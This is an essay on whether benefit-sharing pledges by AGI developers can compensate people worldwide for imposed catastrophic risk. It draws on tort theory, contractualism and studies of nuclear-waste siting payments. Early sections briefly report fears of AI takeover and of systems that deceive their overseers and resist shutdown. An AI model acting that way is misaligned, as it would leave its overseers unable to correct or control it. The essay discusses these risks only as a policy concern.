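# Benefit-sharing pledges as compensation for the global risks of AGI development

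## Why would anyone be owed a share of the gains from AGI?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Several companies are trying to build it, and some have promised to share part of the gains with people who neither own nor build it. Such a promise, from a developer or a government, is called a benefit-sharing pledge. One argument for these pledges is that building AGI endangers everyone, mostly without their consent, and a share of the proceeds might compensate them.

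Much of the argument concerns superintelligence, a stage beyond AGI at which AI greatly exceeds human abilities. *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* (Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn, 2020) describes a future in which cheap machines could replace almost all human labour, including scientific research. Early versions might quickly build better ones, and economic growth might rise by several orders of magnitude. Both the gains to be shared and the danger they would compensate for come from this prospect.

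### What builders and critics fear

The central fear is loss of control. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) uses the term for scenarios in which advanced AI systems come to operate outside human control, with no clear path to regaining it. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation in September 2026, described an extreme case, an AI takeover, in lectures in Toronto that November. In a takeover, he said, AI systems pursue goals and "call the shots", and anyone who wanted to stop them would be as helpless as a private citizen trying to stop the US military (quoted in Wells, *Driverless*, 2026). Christiano thinks it reasonably likely that many people would die during such a transition or shortly after it.

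People could also cause a catastrophe deliberately. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) lists biological weapons and attacks on critical infrastructure as dangers, along with systems that deceive their overseers and resist shutdown.

Some of the starkest estimates come from inside the industry. In November 2026, Christiano, speaking as a private citizen, said that the risk of an AI takeover over the next year looked more like 10% than 1% (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*). Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety research team at Anthropic, puts the odds of human extinction within a decade above 10%, according to Axios. In the prospectus it filed in October 2026 before selling shares to the public, Anthropic warned investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include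 human extinction*).

These figures are personal judgements about something that has never happened, and they do not all refer to the same event. Some concern a takeover within a year, for example, and others extinction within ten. Reports of one person's estimate can also differ. Nolan reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, sees a 10% to 25% chance that AI destroys humanity, while Axios reports his estimate as a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly". But the case for compensation requires only a probability too large to ignore. With eight billion people in the world, even a 1% chance that everyone dies amounts to 80 million expected deaths.

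### The girl in Azerbaijan

Most dangerous activities put some bystanders at risk. A risk externality is a risk that an activity places on people who take no part in it and have not agreed to it. AGI development is unusual in how many bystanders it puts at risk. Axios compares the 10% estimates of AI catastrophe to a hypothetical warning from Boeing's head of safety that the next generation of aircraft has a one-in-ten chance of ending in catastrophe. Passengers could avoid that risk by not flying, but nobody can opt out of the risk from a company building superintelligence, because it extends to everyone on the planet.

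The danger from AI extends to people who don't use it. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) found in *International AI Safety Report 2026* that more than half the population uses AI in some countries, but that the rate probably remains below 10% across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America. The computer scientist Stuart Russell has accused governments of letting private companies "play Russian roulette with every human being on earth", as Bove (2026) reports in *Big Tech execs playing ‘Russian roulette’ in the AI arms race*.

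One response to the global risks of AGI development is to require consent. In 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from powerful technologies, published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it will be safe and "strong public buy-in". Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn instead proposed payment, in a paper first circulated in 2016 and published in a book in 2020. Bostrom had already proposed a looser idea in his book *Superintelligence*, the "common good principle", which says that developers should build superintelligence only for the benefit of all humanity and in the service of widely shared ethical ideals (reproduced in the reading guide *Superintelligence 28*). That principle concerns the technology's purpose, and the later paper added a reason why particular people have a claim on the proceeds.

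Bostrom and colleagues centre their argument on a little girl in a village in Azerbaijan who has never heard of artificial intelligence but will still bear her share of the risk from superintelligence. They conclude that fairness requires her to receive "some commensurate portion of the benefits if things turn out well". The example is well chosen because the usual replies don't apply to her. An engineer at an AI company earns a salary, an investor hopes for a return, and a user gets to use the product, but the girl has none of these, and nobody has asked her whether she accepts the risk.

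The three authors assumed that superintelligence might come, and asked which policies would then deserve more weight from people of many different outlooks. They did not try to defend one moral theory or prove that superintelligence is coming. They argue that anyone who already cares about fairness to some degree should favour a way of developing AI more if it offers reasonable compensation, or a share of the benefits, to everybody it puts at risk. That includes at least every human alive when the dangerous transition occurs.

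*Policy Desiderata for Superintelligent AI* does not derive the fairness norm from anything deeper, and its wording does not settle how much the norm requires. The girl's portion should be "commensurate", which suggests that it ought to match the risk. Yet under the policy goal drawn from this argument, "universal benefit", everybody gets "some share", and a token payment could satisfy that. *(notes on) Policy Desiderata for Superintelligent AI*, a reader's summary of the paper, adopts the stronger reading, proportional benefit. The difference matters because a fixed sum divided among eight billion people leaves each with a small fraction of it, while each still bears the full risk of dying in a global catastrophe.

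### The Risk Compensation Principle

Bostrom and colleagues think that policymakers overlook risk externalities outside AI too. They propose a general Risk Compensation Principle, under which policymakers who aim at the public good should consider arranging payment for people put at risk by someone else's activity. The payment covers the "probabilistic harm", roughly the size of the harm multiplied by its probability. The principle applies most strongly where nobody could fully compensate the victims afterwards, for instance because they would be dead or because whoever caused the harm would lack the money or insurance.

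AGI fits that description closely. Nolan quotes a warning in Anthropic's prospectus that no single insurer, and potentially not even the whole insurance industry, may have the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident. The company also has a legal duty that might weakly cover people like the girl in the village. It is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a requirement to balance stockholders' financial interests against, among other things, "the best interests of those materially affected by our conduct". If the warnings in the same document are right, that group could include everyone, but the duty is only to weigh their interests, not to pay them.

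The principle comes with a caution that charging developers for the harm they risk, without rewarding them for the wider benefits, can produce worse incentives than doing neither. Many useful activities, especially experiments and inventions, put others at some risk and also bring them benefits for which the inventor cannot charge. Suppose a project would earn its developer $10 million, impose $15 million of expected harm on outsiders, and bring other outsiders $30 million of benefit. Society gains $25 million if the project goes ahead. A developer who pays for none of the harm will go ahead. A developer who must pay for the harm, and gets no reward for the wider benefit, would lose $5 million and so gives up the project.

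The caution matters for AGI, since new medicines and cheaper goods would reach many people who never paid an AI company anything. But it applies only to projects whose wider benefits exceed their probable harm, which is hard to assume when people inside the industry put the chance of catastrophe at one in ten. Gibbs (2026) reports in *AI accident is most likely reason you will die* that Christiano, on joining the OpenAI board, wrote that the industry was not on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level.

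### Paying before, after or only on success

Suppose your neighbour starts making fireworks in the garage, and each year there is a 1% chance of an explosion that would destroy your $300,000 house. Your expected loss is 1% of $300,000, or $3,000 a year.

Your neighbour could pay you $3,000 every January, whether or not anything blows up. This is ex ante compensation, a payment for bearing the risk. Your neighbour could instead promise to replace your house if it burns down, which is ex post compensation, a payment for the harm itself. The remaining option is a share of the profits in any year when the business does well, which is success-contingent compensation. You get nothing if the garage explodes or the fireworks fail to sell, even though you ran the same risk.

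A payment that might never arrive has to be larger to be worth the same. If the business has an even chance of a good year, your cut would have to be $6,000 to average $3,000. In general, if a harm of size *H* has probability *p* and the payment arrives with probability *q*, the payment must be at least *pH*/*q*. That is enough only if you care just about averages. Most people would want more, because the money comes in years when their house is still standing and they need it less.

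Ex post compensation, paid after the harm occurs, cannot work if AGI causes human extinction, because nobody would be left to pay or receive it. It could still work for smaller disasters, such as a cyberattack that shuts down a country's hospitals. The girl's share of the benefits "if things turn out well" depends on success, so she would receive it only in futures where she had escaped the catastrophe. The Risk Compensation Principle, by contrast, concerns probable harm and most naturally calls for payment in advance. Bostrom and colleagues move between the two within two paragraphs, but the difference matters. A promise of future wealth has value on the day it is made only if the holder can rely on it, and even then a child in a village can hardly borrow against it.

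### Other reasons for sharing

Many people who want to share the gains from AI are thinking about jobs, and most are not thinking about the risk of extinction. If AI replaces human labour, the people it puts out of work have a clear claim to relief, and the claim grows with the number of jobs lost. That relief would compensate them for a harm they had already suffered, so someone who kept their job would have no such claim, however great the danger they had lived through.

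Bostrom and colleagues treat inequality as a separate concern. Wages are more evenly spread than income from capital, so machines that replace workers would tend to move income towards the machines' owners. They also make an argument from insurance. While nobody knows who will build superintelligence first, most people would benefit from agreeing in advance that the winner will share, because an extra dollar means less to the very rich than to anyone else. This argument is weaker now than in 2016 because a handful of companies clearly lead the field. They also point out that giving everyone on earth $40,000 a year would take only 5% of world output if the world economy grew to between 50 and 75 times its 2017 size.

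Companies may also share gains to keep the public on their side. Axios reports that Americans were souring on AI over jobs, power bills and data centres long before extinction became a mainstream topic. That gives companies good reason to spend money on voters who could block their plans, but very little reason to spend it on people without that power, such as those in rural Azerbaijan.

The arguments for sharing the gains from AGI depend on different facts. If AGI left every job intact and its wealth spread evenly without intervention, the arguments from unemployment and inequality would no longer apply, but the developers would still owe compensation for putting everyone's life at risk. If AGI had been safe from the start, the developers would not owe that compensation, but unemployed workers would need help just as much. There is also a moral claim to a share of the benefits that depends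 on neither risk nor need.

A single pledge can serve several of these purposes, and its supporters often hope it will. The main kinds of pledge differ in what they offer and how soon they could deliver it.

| Pledge | What it offers | When it could pay |
|---|---|---|
| Windfall clause | A donation of a rising share of profits that are very large relative to the world economy | After such profits arrive |
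| Capped profit | Everything above a limit on investors' returns, for a nonprofit (OpenAI's former arrangement) | After investors reach the limit |
| Pledge of shares | Part of the ownership of an AI company | On transfer, though the value depends on the company |
| Public wealth fund | Shares in AI companies, which a state-run fund holds for citizens | Once the fund's assets earn money |
| Universal basic income | A regular cash payment to everyone, without a test of need or work | As soon as someone funds it |
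| Access commitment | Use of AI models, computing power or training, in place of money | As soon as the provider opens access |

The windfall clause and the profit cap are designed to pay out only if the developer succeeds. Basic income and access to AI could begin before anyone builds AGI, while the people who bear the risk are still alive to use them.

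## When does payment make an imposed risk fair?

Even if the neighbour who makes fireworks in the garage paid you $3,000 every January, you might still object that nobody asked you. Lawyers and philosophers have long argued over whether payment can resolve that objection. Most of their examples involve reservoirs, aircraft and car traffic, but the arguments also apply to AGI and the girl in Azerbaijan.

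### Risks that only one side imposes

People endanger one another all the time, and no society could pay for every exposure to risk. Tort law settles when one person must pay for injuring another. In *Fairness and Utility in Tort Theory*, George Fletcher (1972) proposed that victims have a right to payment for injuries from a nonreciprocal risk, meaning one "greater in degree and different in order from" any risk they impose in return.

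Two aircraft in the same airspace endanger each other about equally. If they collide, neither owner has to pay the other unless somebody flew or maintained a plane carelessly. But an aircraft also endangers the people in the houses below, who don't endanger it. If it crashes into a house, the aircraft's owner must pay even if nobody was careless. In one English case, water from a new reservoir flooded a neighbouring coal mine, and the courts made the reservoir's owner pay although he had been free to build it. Fletcher thinks the mine's owner would have lost in textile country, where many people had mills, dams and reservoirs of their own.

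The test rests on the principle that everyone has a right to roughly the same security from risk. Compensation substitutes for the security a victim has lost, but it does not come with a right to stop the activity, because society may need some people to bear more risk than others. Fletcher contrasted this with an approach under which victims get nothing if the risk did society more good than harm. The girl's claim would then depend on whether AGI's expected benefits to humanity exceed its expected harms, whereas under Fletcher's test it depends only on the risks she and the developers impose on each other.

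The risk to the girl is plainly nonreciprocal, because nothing she does endangers an AI company. That remains true even though the company's own staff would also die in an extinction. The test compares the risks that two parties impose on each other, and the girl doesn't impose the developers' risk on them. Similarly, an aircraft's owner still has to pay for the house it crashes into when the pilot dies too. If several companies race to build AGI, however, each endangers the others to a similar degree, like aircraft in the same airspace, so none has much of a claim against the rest.

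Fletcher allows two excuses, compulsion and unavoidable ignorance. In one case he cites, a court excused a cab driver who leapt from his moving cab to escape a gunman, endangering a crowd of pedestrians. An AI company might plead that it has to race because a less careful rival would otherwise win. That is a weak form of compulsion, since nobody forced its founders to enter the race. A company whose prospectus warns of human extinction can't plead ignorance. A good excuse would release the company, but the victim would still have a claim, and Fletcher suggests that such victims might have priority in a social insurance scheme.

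The test covers injuries but not exposure to risk, so a family whose house the aircraft narrowly misses gets nothing. To extend it to a benefit-sharing pledge, one has to add that exposure itself reduces a person's security and so calls for payment even if the harm never comes. The principle of equal security allows that step, but Fletcher does not take it.

Some critics reject the test altogether. Adam Slavny, in *Nonreciprocity and the Moral Basis of Liability to Compensate*, finds no compelling moral reason to care about nonreciprocity. In Slavny's view, it is overridden by how far each party could have avoided the risk and who gets the benefits of the risky activity. Both considerations currently favour the girl, because she cannot avoid the risk, the companies could avoid it by not building AGI, and their shareholders get the profits. But if it matters who benefits, then sharing the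 gains from AGI changes what the companies owe. The more of those gains the girl receives, the less she can complain of bearing a risk for somebody else's profit.

### A fair system of risks

In *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk* (2004), the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson gives sharing a more central place. He starts from a moral right not to be exposed to risk by other people and asks what could override it. He reaches his answer through a series of rules, each correcting a fault in the previous one.

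Hansson considers allowing any risk that belongs to a social system of risk-taking from which the exposed person gains. Two simpler rules have problems. If a risk were acceptable whenever the total benefits exceeded it, a factory could poison its neighbours as long as the rest of Sweden gained enough. Requiring the benefits to each exposed person to exceed the risk to that person would protect the neighbours, but it would also stop nearly all traffic, because you gain nothing from most strangers' driving. People can get round this second problem by exchanging risks, so that I may drive near you if you may drive near me. They can also exchange different risks, as when you live beside a factory that makes something I use and I live beside one that makes something you use.

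This still permits too much. One class could live in safety while another did all the dangerous work and ended up only slightly better off than it would be outside society. Both would gain, but very unequally. Hansson's final criterion therefore requires that the risk be "part of an equitable social system for risk-taking that works to her advantage".

This criterion sets two conditions for the girl. She must come out ahead even after counting the risk, and she must get a fair share of the advantages. A token payment would fail both conditions, but a large one might succeed, whether it came as cash, medicines or schooling. The developer must also justify exposing this particular girl to the risk, not just argue that AGI is worth the risk in general.

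A defender of AGI might point out that the girl already benefits from vaccines, electricity and phones, and that other people bore some of the dangers of producing them. This sharing of risks is a good reason to accept a new chemical plant, but a poor reason to accept a 10% chance that everybody dies. That risk would outweigh the others in the exchange, so the gains from AGI itself would have to make up for it. Hansson calls his criterion preliminary and does not say how to measure a fair share.

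### Taking a right for a price

The people under Fletcher's flight path can collect money after a crash, but they can't ground the aircraft. Guido Calabresi and Douglas Melamed gave lawyers terms for this difference in *Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability* (1972). A property rule protects your ownership of your house. Anyone who wants it must agree on a price with you, and you can refuse every offer. A liability rule protects your car against collisions. Another driver can wreck it without your consent, but must then pay an amount that a court or other outside body sets. They also describe inalienable rights, which even a willing owner may not sell. For example, you can't sell yourself into slavery.

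Calabresi and Melamed did not think consent should always be required. A driver can't bargain in advance with everyone the car might hit. If a town wants to buy land for a park from a thousand owners, each of them can hold out for most of the profit, and the sale may collapse even though everyone would have gained from it. A liability rule avoids these problems, but owners sometimes receive less than the thing was worth to them.

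If a property rule protected people's safety from AGI, developers would need the consent of everyone AGI endangers before building it. Under a liability rule, they could build it without that consent as long as they paid compensation. Bostrom and colleagues' Risk Compensation Principle is closer to a liability rule, because it provides for payment and gives the people at risk no veto.

In chapter 4 of *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick asked why this kind of permission should not extend to any violation of rights, provided the violator pays full compensation, meaning enough to leave the victim "no worse off than he otherwise would have been". The idea is especially attractive for risks, since nobody can get consent from everyone an aircraft might hit.

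Nozick found two difficulties with letting people violate others' rights as long as they pay compensation. First, if anyone could break your arm provided they paid you afterwards, you would live in fear of it even if you were certain to be paid. Paying the people with broken arms does nothing for those who were afraid but never got hurt. Second, full compensation only brings the victim back to where they started, so all the profit goes to the person who took the right, whereas in a normal sale the seller would get some of it.

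Nozick let society forbid some risky activities, but he argued that if it bans someone from doing something ordinary because it might harm others, it should compensate that person for the serious disadvantages the ban causes. A person with epilepsy who is barred from driving, for example, has a claim to help with taxi fares. AI companies would struggle to claim much on this ground if a government stopped them from building superintelligence, because the principle protects activities that most people take part in and rely on.

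### The dead cannot be paid

No sum could leave a dead person "no worse off". Robert Goodin's *Theories of compensation* (1991) helps to explain why death differs from other losses by distinguishing two kinds of compensation. Means-replacing compensation gives people another way to pursue an end they already had, as an artificial leg does for someone who has lost a leg. Ends-displacing compensation offers a different end in place of the one they lost, as when someone who has lost a child receives enough money for a long holiday. Goodin thinks the second kind is inferior because people care about their own particular projects and attachments.

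Some losses can't be compensated either by helping people pursue their old ends or by offering them new ones. *The Irreplaceability of Place* argues this about residents of small island states who lose their homeland, and adds that offering them substitute ends may make the harm worse. Death is a more extreme case, because it leaves nobody to pursue the old ends or take up new ones. After an ordinary fatal accident, a court can at least order payment to the family, but human extinction would leave no family to pay.

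The best reply is to pay people for the exposure while they are alive. If the girl gets a better school this year, she has received something for the risk, whatever happens ten years from now. In Goodin's terms this is ends-displacing, because a school doesn't protect the rest of her life from AGI. But it is a real benefit, and people often accept some danger to get other things they want.

A payment could also replace the security that AGI takes from the girl by protecting her from other dangers. Suppose AGI adds one percentage point to her chance of dying before she is 40. If a new clinic and safer roads took one point off that chance, she would be as likely to reach 40 as before. This would be easiest in poor countries, where many deaths are preventable, and harder for a healthy person in Switzerland, who faces fewer dangers that money could remove. This approach also leaves out much of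 what extinction would destroy. The girl may care whether her parents, her village and her language survive, and safer roads would not protect them from AGI.

Both versions of this reply depend on paying early, so they do nothing for a windfall clause.

### Paid only if all goes well

Compensation that depends on success would reach the girl only if she had escaped the catastrophe. Whether this is a fatal flaw depends on when one judges a person's complaint. Contractualists, who follow the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, have debated this most sharply. In their view, an action is wrong if it would break any set of principles that nobody could reasonably reject. They compare individual people's complaints without adding them up, so preventing mild headaches, however many, could not justify killing one person. That leaves open how to treat someone who faces only a chance of harm.

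Ex ante contractualists judge each person's complaint about a risk before anyone knows who will suffer, and discount it in proportion to how unlikely the harm is. Johann Frick defends this view in *Contractualism and social risk* (2015). In his main example, a virus will kill a million children unless they receive one of two vaccines. One vaccine saves every child but leaves each of them with a limp. The other gives each child a 999 in 1,000 chance of full health and a 1 in 1,000 chance of death. Frick favours the riskier vaccine because it gives every child better prospects, although about 1,000 of them will die.

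This gives defenders of pledges their best reply. Before AGI arrives, the girl faces a range of possible futures, and a share of the gains in the good ones improves her prospects overall. She could reasonably reject a rule that lets companies build AGI and keep all the gains if another rule would let them build it and share them. Without sharing, she would bear the risk with no chance of benefiting. Sharing would make her more like the children in Frick's example, who get the benefit of the vaccine as well as its risk.

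Ex post contractualists object that someone will eventually be harmed. They look ahead to the expected outcome and give the future victim's complaint full weight, even if no one yet knows who the victim will be. Richard Endörfer (2025), in *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions*, illustrates the objection with Jeb, an Amish farmer borrowed from the philosopher Rahul Kumar. Jeb never flies but lives under a flight path, and he loses his left arm when a piece of falling debris hits him. Ten million people live in the same position, each with a one-in-a-million lifetime chance of being hit, so about ten of them will be.

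Suppose $500,000 would make up for the injury. The airlines could pay that sum to each person who gets hit, or they could give everyone under the flight path 50 cents in advance and nothing more. Each scheme is worth 50 cents per person on average, so raising the advance payment to a dollar makes it the better deal for anyone who cares only about averages. Ex ante contractualists would then have to tell the injured Jeb that he is owed nothing beyond his dollar, which Endörfer calls callous. He considers several defences. One is that people fear ending up like Jeb, but a slightly larger advance payment could make up for that fear. Another is that everyone has a duty to help an injured man. If that duty covers only a ride to hospital, it leaves Jeb far worse off than he needs to be. If it covers the whole $500,000, ex post contractualists could accept air travel too, and the ex ante view would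 lose its main advantage, which is that it forbids less.

*On Ex Ante Contractualism* likewise concludes that contractualists should take the ex post view, because the alternative has implications that few of them could accept. Critics usually object that the ex post view would ban flying, driving and most construction, since each is nearly certain to injure somebody. Endörfer answers that guaranteeing victims full compensation removes their complaint, so the activity can go ahead. But this works only for injuries that money can repair. If an activity will foreseeably kill bystanders for much smaller benefits to others, he thinks it should stop.

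As Endörfer states it, this strict view applies only when the chance that at least one person suffers the harm is close to 100%, so it need not forbid AGI. For Jeb and his neighbours that chance is above 99.99%. If AGI carries a 10% risk of extinction, each person's danger is 100,000 times greater than Jeb's, but the chance that extinction kills anyone is only 10%. Below the threshold, ex post contractualists may discount the harm by its probability, much as their opponents do. That seems wrong. The threshold suits accidents that strike a few people separately, and a risk should not become easier to justify because everyone would die together.

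*Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk* offers another option, "objective ex ante contractualism". It lets us discount a complaint for objective risk, a chance that exists in the world, but not for epistemic risk, which comes from our own ignorance. The distinction could matter a great deal for AGI. When a researcher gives a 10% chance of losing control, much of that figure may reflect ignorance about how the system works. If a design is in fact certain to escape control, the girl's complaint against building it might deserve its full weight, whatever odds the researchers give.

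Relying on averages is also a problem. Planners can justify using them for road safety because thousands of accidents a year even out, so a policy with fewer expected deaths will almost certainly have fewer actual ones. Hansson points out that this doesn't happen with a nuclear war or a comparable threat to human life. Nor does it happen with extinction by AI, which can occur only once. A pledge that is generous on average may still leave the girl with either a fortune or nothing.

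If a pledge pays only on success, developers could also set aside a fund in advance to compensate the survivors of a disaster. No fund could compensate anyone after extinction, so for that risk the defence of these pledges depends entirely on the ex ante view.

### A price nobody can refuse

Under a liability rule, a court or another outside body decides what the victim gets, whereas a developer making a voluntary pledge decides for itself how much to pay, to whom, and when. The people at risk can't reject the arrangement, because refusing the money would not remove the danger.

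In *Compensation as Moral Repair and as Moral Justification for Risks*, Madeleine Hayenhjelm (2019) objects to Nozick's account that if a payment is adequate whenever the victim would supposedly not mind the harm, the person causing the harm gets to judge what the victim would not mind. Hayenhjelm quotes Peter Railton's complaint that compensation becomes "nothing but a price attached to the pursuit of one's own ends".

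The girl might happily take the money if asked, but Hayenhjelm argues that this would not amount to consent. A voter who has read only one candidate's policies may prefer that candidate today, but nobody else may cast her vote on that basis, because she has a right to decide when she knows enough. Hayenhjelm also worries that if compensation means leaving people no worse off, someone who lacks food and shelter is cheap to compensate, and others could do almost anything to her as long as they provided both. A small sum might greatly improve the girl's village, but that would be because the village had so little before, and the risk to it could still be large.

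The best reply to a demand for consent is that nobody could obtain it from eight billion people. Hansson points out that if everyone exposed to a risk had a veto, people could stop their neighbours from driving through town or heating their houses with coal. Everyone would block everyone else, in what he calls a "society of stalemates". One holdout could stop AGI even if its risks were tiny. Appealing to what people would agree to in an ideal discussion does not help much either, because reasonable people follow different rules when they face uncertainty.

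This reply defeats the demand for unanimous consent, but it doesn't show that people should have no say. When a government forces a homeowner to sell so that it can build a railway, the homeowner has no veto, but a legislature has authorised the purchase and a court can review the price. Parliaments could similarly decide whether to allow AGI development, and an independent body could decide what the developers must pay, whereas a company that writes its own pledge makes both decisions alone.

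Whoever sets the price also determines who gets the profit. Suppose a project is worth $100,000 to a developer for every person it endangers, and each person would accept the danger for $10,000. A developer that pays full compensation pays each person $10,000 and keeps $90,000. If the people at risk could refuse, they might bargain for half that profit as well, and receive $55,000 each. So a pledge can satisfy Nozick's definition of full compensation and still give people far less than they would get in a free exchange.

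Hayenhjelm concludes that an advance offer of compensation cannot by itself justify imposing a risk. But a country that has agreed to build a nuclear power station, for instance, can pay the people who live beside it, because they bear more of the danger than everyone else. Benefit-sharing could similarly compensate the people who bear more of the risk from AGI after a legitimate decision to build it, but it can't replace that decision.

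### What developers would owe anyway

Even a large payment, made early and at a price an independent body had set, would face another difficulty, because the girl may already have a right to the money.

Iason Gabriel and Atoosa Kasirzadeh (2026), in *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology*, argue that everyone is entitled to benefit materially from advanced technologies such as AI. Gabriel works at Google DeepMind, one of the companies trying to build AGI. The two philosophers give five arguments:

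- **Human rights.** The Universal Declaration of Human Rights gives everyone a right to share in the benefits of science. If a technology becomes the best practical way to provide food, health care or education, people who lack these things have a claim to it. The claim runs out once their needs are met.
- **Beneficence.** People who can do enormous good at a comparatively small cost should do it. The Chamberlens, a family of barber-surgeons in London, invented the obstetric forceps in the early 1600s and kept them secret for more than three generations while women and babies died. Volvo let other carmakers use its three-point seat belt without charge.
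- **Luck of birth.** A child born in sub-Saharan Africa is fifteen times more likely to die before the age of five than one born in a rich country. This is unfair, and access to technology is a powerful way to make people's chances more equal.
- **Shared knowledge.** AI companies build on centuries of mathematics and science, publicly funded education and data that other people produced. They owe something back to everyone who sustains that common stock.
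- **Unjust institutions.** The rules of the world economy bind everybody and leave many people deprived. Those who profit from them should help to put this right, and advanced technology gives developers unusual power to do so.

None of these arguments depends on AGI being dangerous. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh do list imposed risk as another reason to share benefits, and note that the people affected may have a claim to compensation, but they do not develop the idea.

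If any of the five arguments succeeds, a developer may already owe what it pledges. If your employer owes you $2,000 in wages and then injures you by dropping a crate on your foot, a cheque for $2,000 would cover the wages but not the injury. Similarly, if a developer already owes the girl a share of the benefits, giving her that share does not compensate her for the risk. Goodin's *Compensation and redistribution* distinguishes compensation, which normally restores people to their previous position, from redistribution, which sets out to change that position. Giving a poor child a share of the world's new wealth looks much more like redistribution.

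One reply compares the girl's position with a world in which nobody builds AGI, which is the comparison in Nozick's definition. That world has no gains from AGI to share, so whatever she receives from them leaves her better off than she would otherwise have been. But this comparison suits some of the five arguments better than others. It suits the argument about returning AGI profits to the common stock of knowledge, because without AGI there would be no such profits. It suits the argument from her right to basic health care less well, because she has that right whether or not anyone builds AGI, and a developer that pays for her clinic is meeting a claim she already had.

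The developer may not have owed anyone the clinic, however. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh discuss a common view of human rights on which states have the first duty to fulfil them. If a stranger dropped the crate on your foot and then paid the wages your employer owed you, the stranger would not have owed you that money, and you might fairly count it as compensation for the injury. Yet Gabriel and Kasirzadeh also think that when states fail, the duty can pass to whoever is able to help, in which case a very rich AI company would owe people the clinic anyway.

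The more promising reply is that a pledge can be big enough to cover both a share of the benefits and compensation for the risk. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh say that everyone should receive something significant, but they don't put a figure on what developers owe, and they accept that the people who build a technology may keep more than others do. A pledge could therefore add a separate payment for risk. To find its size, one can imagine a developer that builds an equally profitable AGI without endangering anyone. Whatever that developer would owe the girl is her share of the benefits, and only what she receives beyond it can count as compensation. A promise to donate a fixed percentage of profits doesn't add a payment for risk, because the percentage would be the same if the chance of catastrophe were 10%, 1% or zero.

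## Do people accept a risk when they are paid for it?

Governments and companies have often offered money to places that would host a waste dump or a power plant, so there is some evidence on how people respond. In the best-known study, offering money cut support by half instead of raising it.

### The village beside the mountain

In the early 1990s Switzerland needed somewhere to bury low- and intermediate-level radioactive waste. One candidate site was a mountain beside Wolfenschiessen, a village of about 2,000 people in the canton of Nidwalden. In 1993 the economists Bruno Frey and Felix Oberholzer-Gee surveyed 305 residents there and published the results in *The Cost of Price Incentives* (1997). Interviewers asked residents to imagine that experts had examined the site and that the national parliament had decided to build a repository there, then asked how they would vote on the plan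 at a town meeting. About 51% said they would accept it.

The interviewers then repeated the question, adding that parliament would pay every resident a yearly sum out of general taxes. They offered some people $2,175 a year, others $4,350 and others $6,525. Support fell to about 25%, and the size of the offer made little difference. When people refused, the interviewers raised the offer, but only one person switched to yes. In some cases the raised offer was $8,700, well above a month's income for most households.

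Frey (1997), in *From the Price to the Crowding Effect*, treats the Wolfenschiessen result as a case of crowding out, in which a payment weakens a reason people already had for doing something. A higher price normally makes people more willing to supply something, but here crowding out seems to have outweighed that effect.

The study covered only one village, and no money changed hands. The same people also answered both questions, minutes apart, so someone who had just agreed out of public spirit may have heard the second question as a test of their motives. Offering money to a random half of the village and nothing to the other half would have avoided that problem.

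### Why would an offer of money reduce support?

Frey and Oberholzer-Gee's explanation is that payment crowds out civic duty. The waste has to go somewhere, and villagers who have used nuclear electricity for years may feel obliged to accept it nearby. Once parliament offers money, they instead consider whether the deal is a good one, and many decide that it isn't.

Later surveys suggest that the sense of duty is real. In a 2023 survey reported in gfs.bern's *Proposed deep repository for radioactive waste currently enjoys majority acceptance*, 84% of Swiss respondents agreed that it is only fair to store Swiss waste in Switzerland. About a quarter, however, had no interest in the subject as long as the repository was not in their neighbourhood. Nagra's *What does Switzerland think about the deep geological repository?* puts national acceptance of a repository at 66%. Nagra, which plans to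 build the repository, commissioned both surveys.

The villagers may instead have felt insulted. Of those who turned the money down, 83% told the researchers they could not be bribed. This explanation is close to the first but has a different practical consequence. If people object to someone buying their vote, a payment that doesn't depend on how they vote should offend them less.

The offer may also have alarmed people, who might reasonably have taken a payment of $6,525 a year as a sign that the risk was greater than they had thought. Frey and Oberholzer-Gee asked residents whether they saw a link between the size of the payment and the level of risk, and only about 6% did. That counts against this explanation but doesn't rule it out, since people are often poor judges of what changed their minds.

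These explanations don't apply equally well to AGI. The girl in Azerbaijan has no civic duty to bear a risk for companies in California, so paying her can't crowd one out. An offer is also unlikely to reveal a hidden danger, because the companies already warn publicly of human extinction. But it could easily look like a bribe, especially if it came from a company that wanted permission to continue.

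### Places that took the money

South Korea's government twice tried to pay a community to host a nuclear waste site, under different rules. The site came with a large package of public money, and in 2003 the head of Buan county applied to host it without first holding a vote. Residents protested for months and fought with police, and the government gave up on Buan. In 2005 it passed a law that guaranteed the host about 300 billion won, then roughly $300 million, and required a local referendum. Four places competed, and the city of Gyeongju won with almost 90% of its voters in favour.

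The vote was probably important, but the new law also kept spent nuclear fuel, the most dangerous waste, out of the site and made the money more certain. Competition may have helped too, by making the repository a prize that another city could win.

In Sweden, a municipality can normally veto a nuclear waste repository. Östhammar and Oskarshamn were the final two candidates to host the repository for the country's spent fuel. In 2009 they agreed with the waste company on a development package of up to 2 billion kronor, with about three-quarters going to the municipality that was not chosen. That split makes the package hard to mistake for a bribe. Östhammar was chosen, and its council approved the project in 2020 by 38 votes to 11. Both municipalities already had nuclear power stations and were fairly friendly to the industry, so it is hard to say how much the money contributed to the approval.

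Nevada had much less control over whether it would host nuclear waste. In 1987 the US Congress made Yucca Mountain the only site the government would study as a repository for the country's high-level waste. Howard Kunreuther and colleagues asked Nevadans whether a tax rebate of $1,000 to $5,000 a year would change their view of the repository, and found no clear effect. The state formally objected to the site in 2002, but Congress overrode the objection.

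Three countries are too few to prove that control makes payment work, but other evidence supports the idea. Frey reports that direct participation in politics through referendums tends to raise civic virtue. In the Swiss government's *Survey into attitudes to radioactive waste*, 60% of respondents said that if a repository came near their homes, they would want to be personally informed about it and to take part in the decision.

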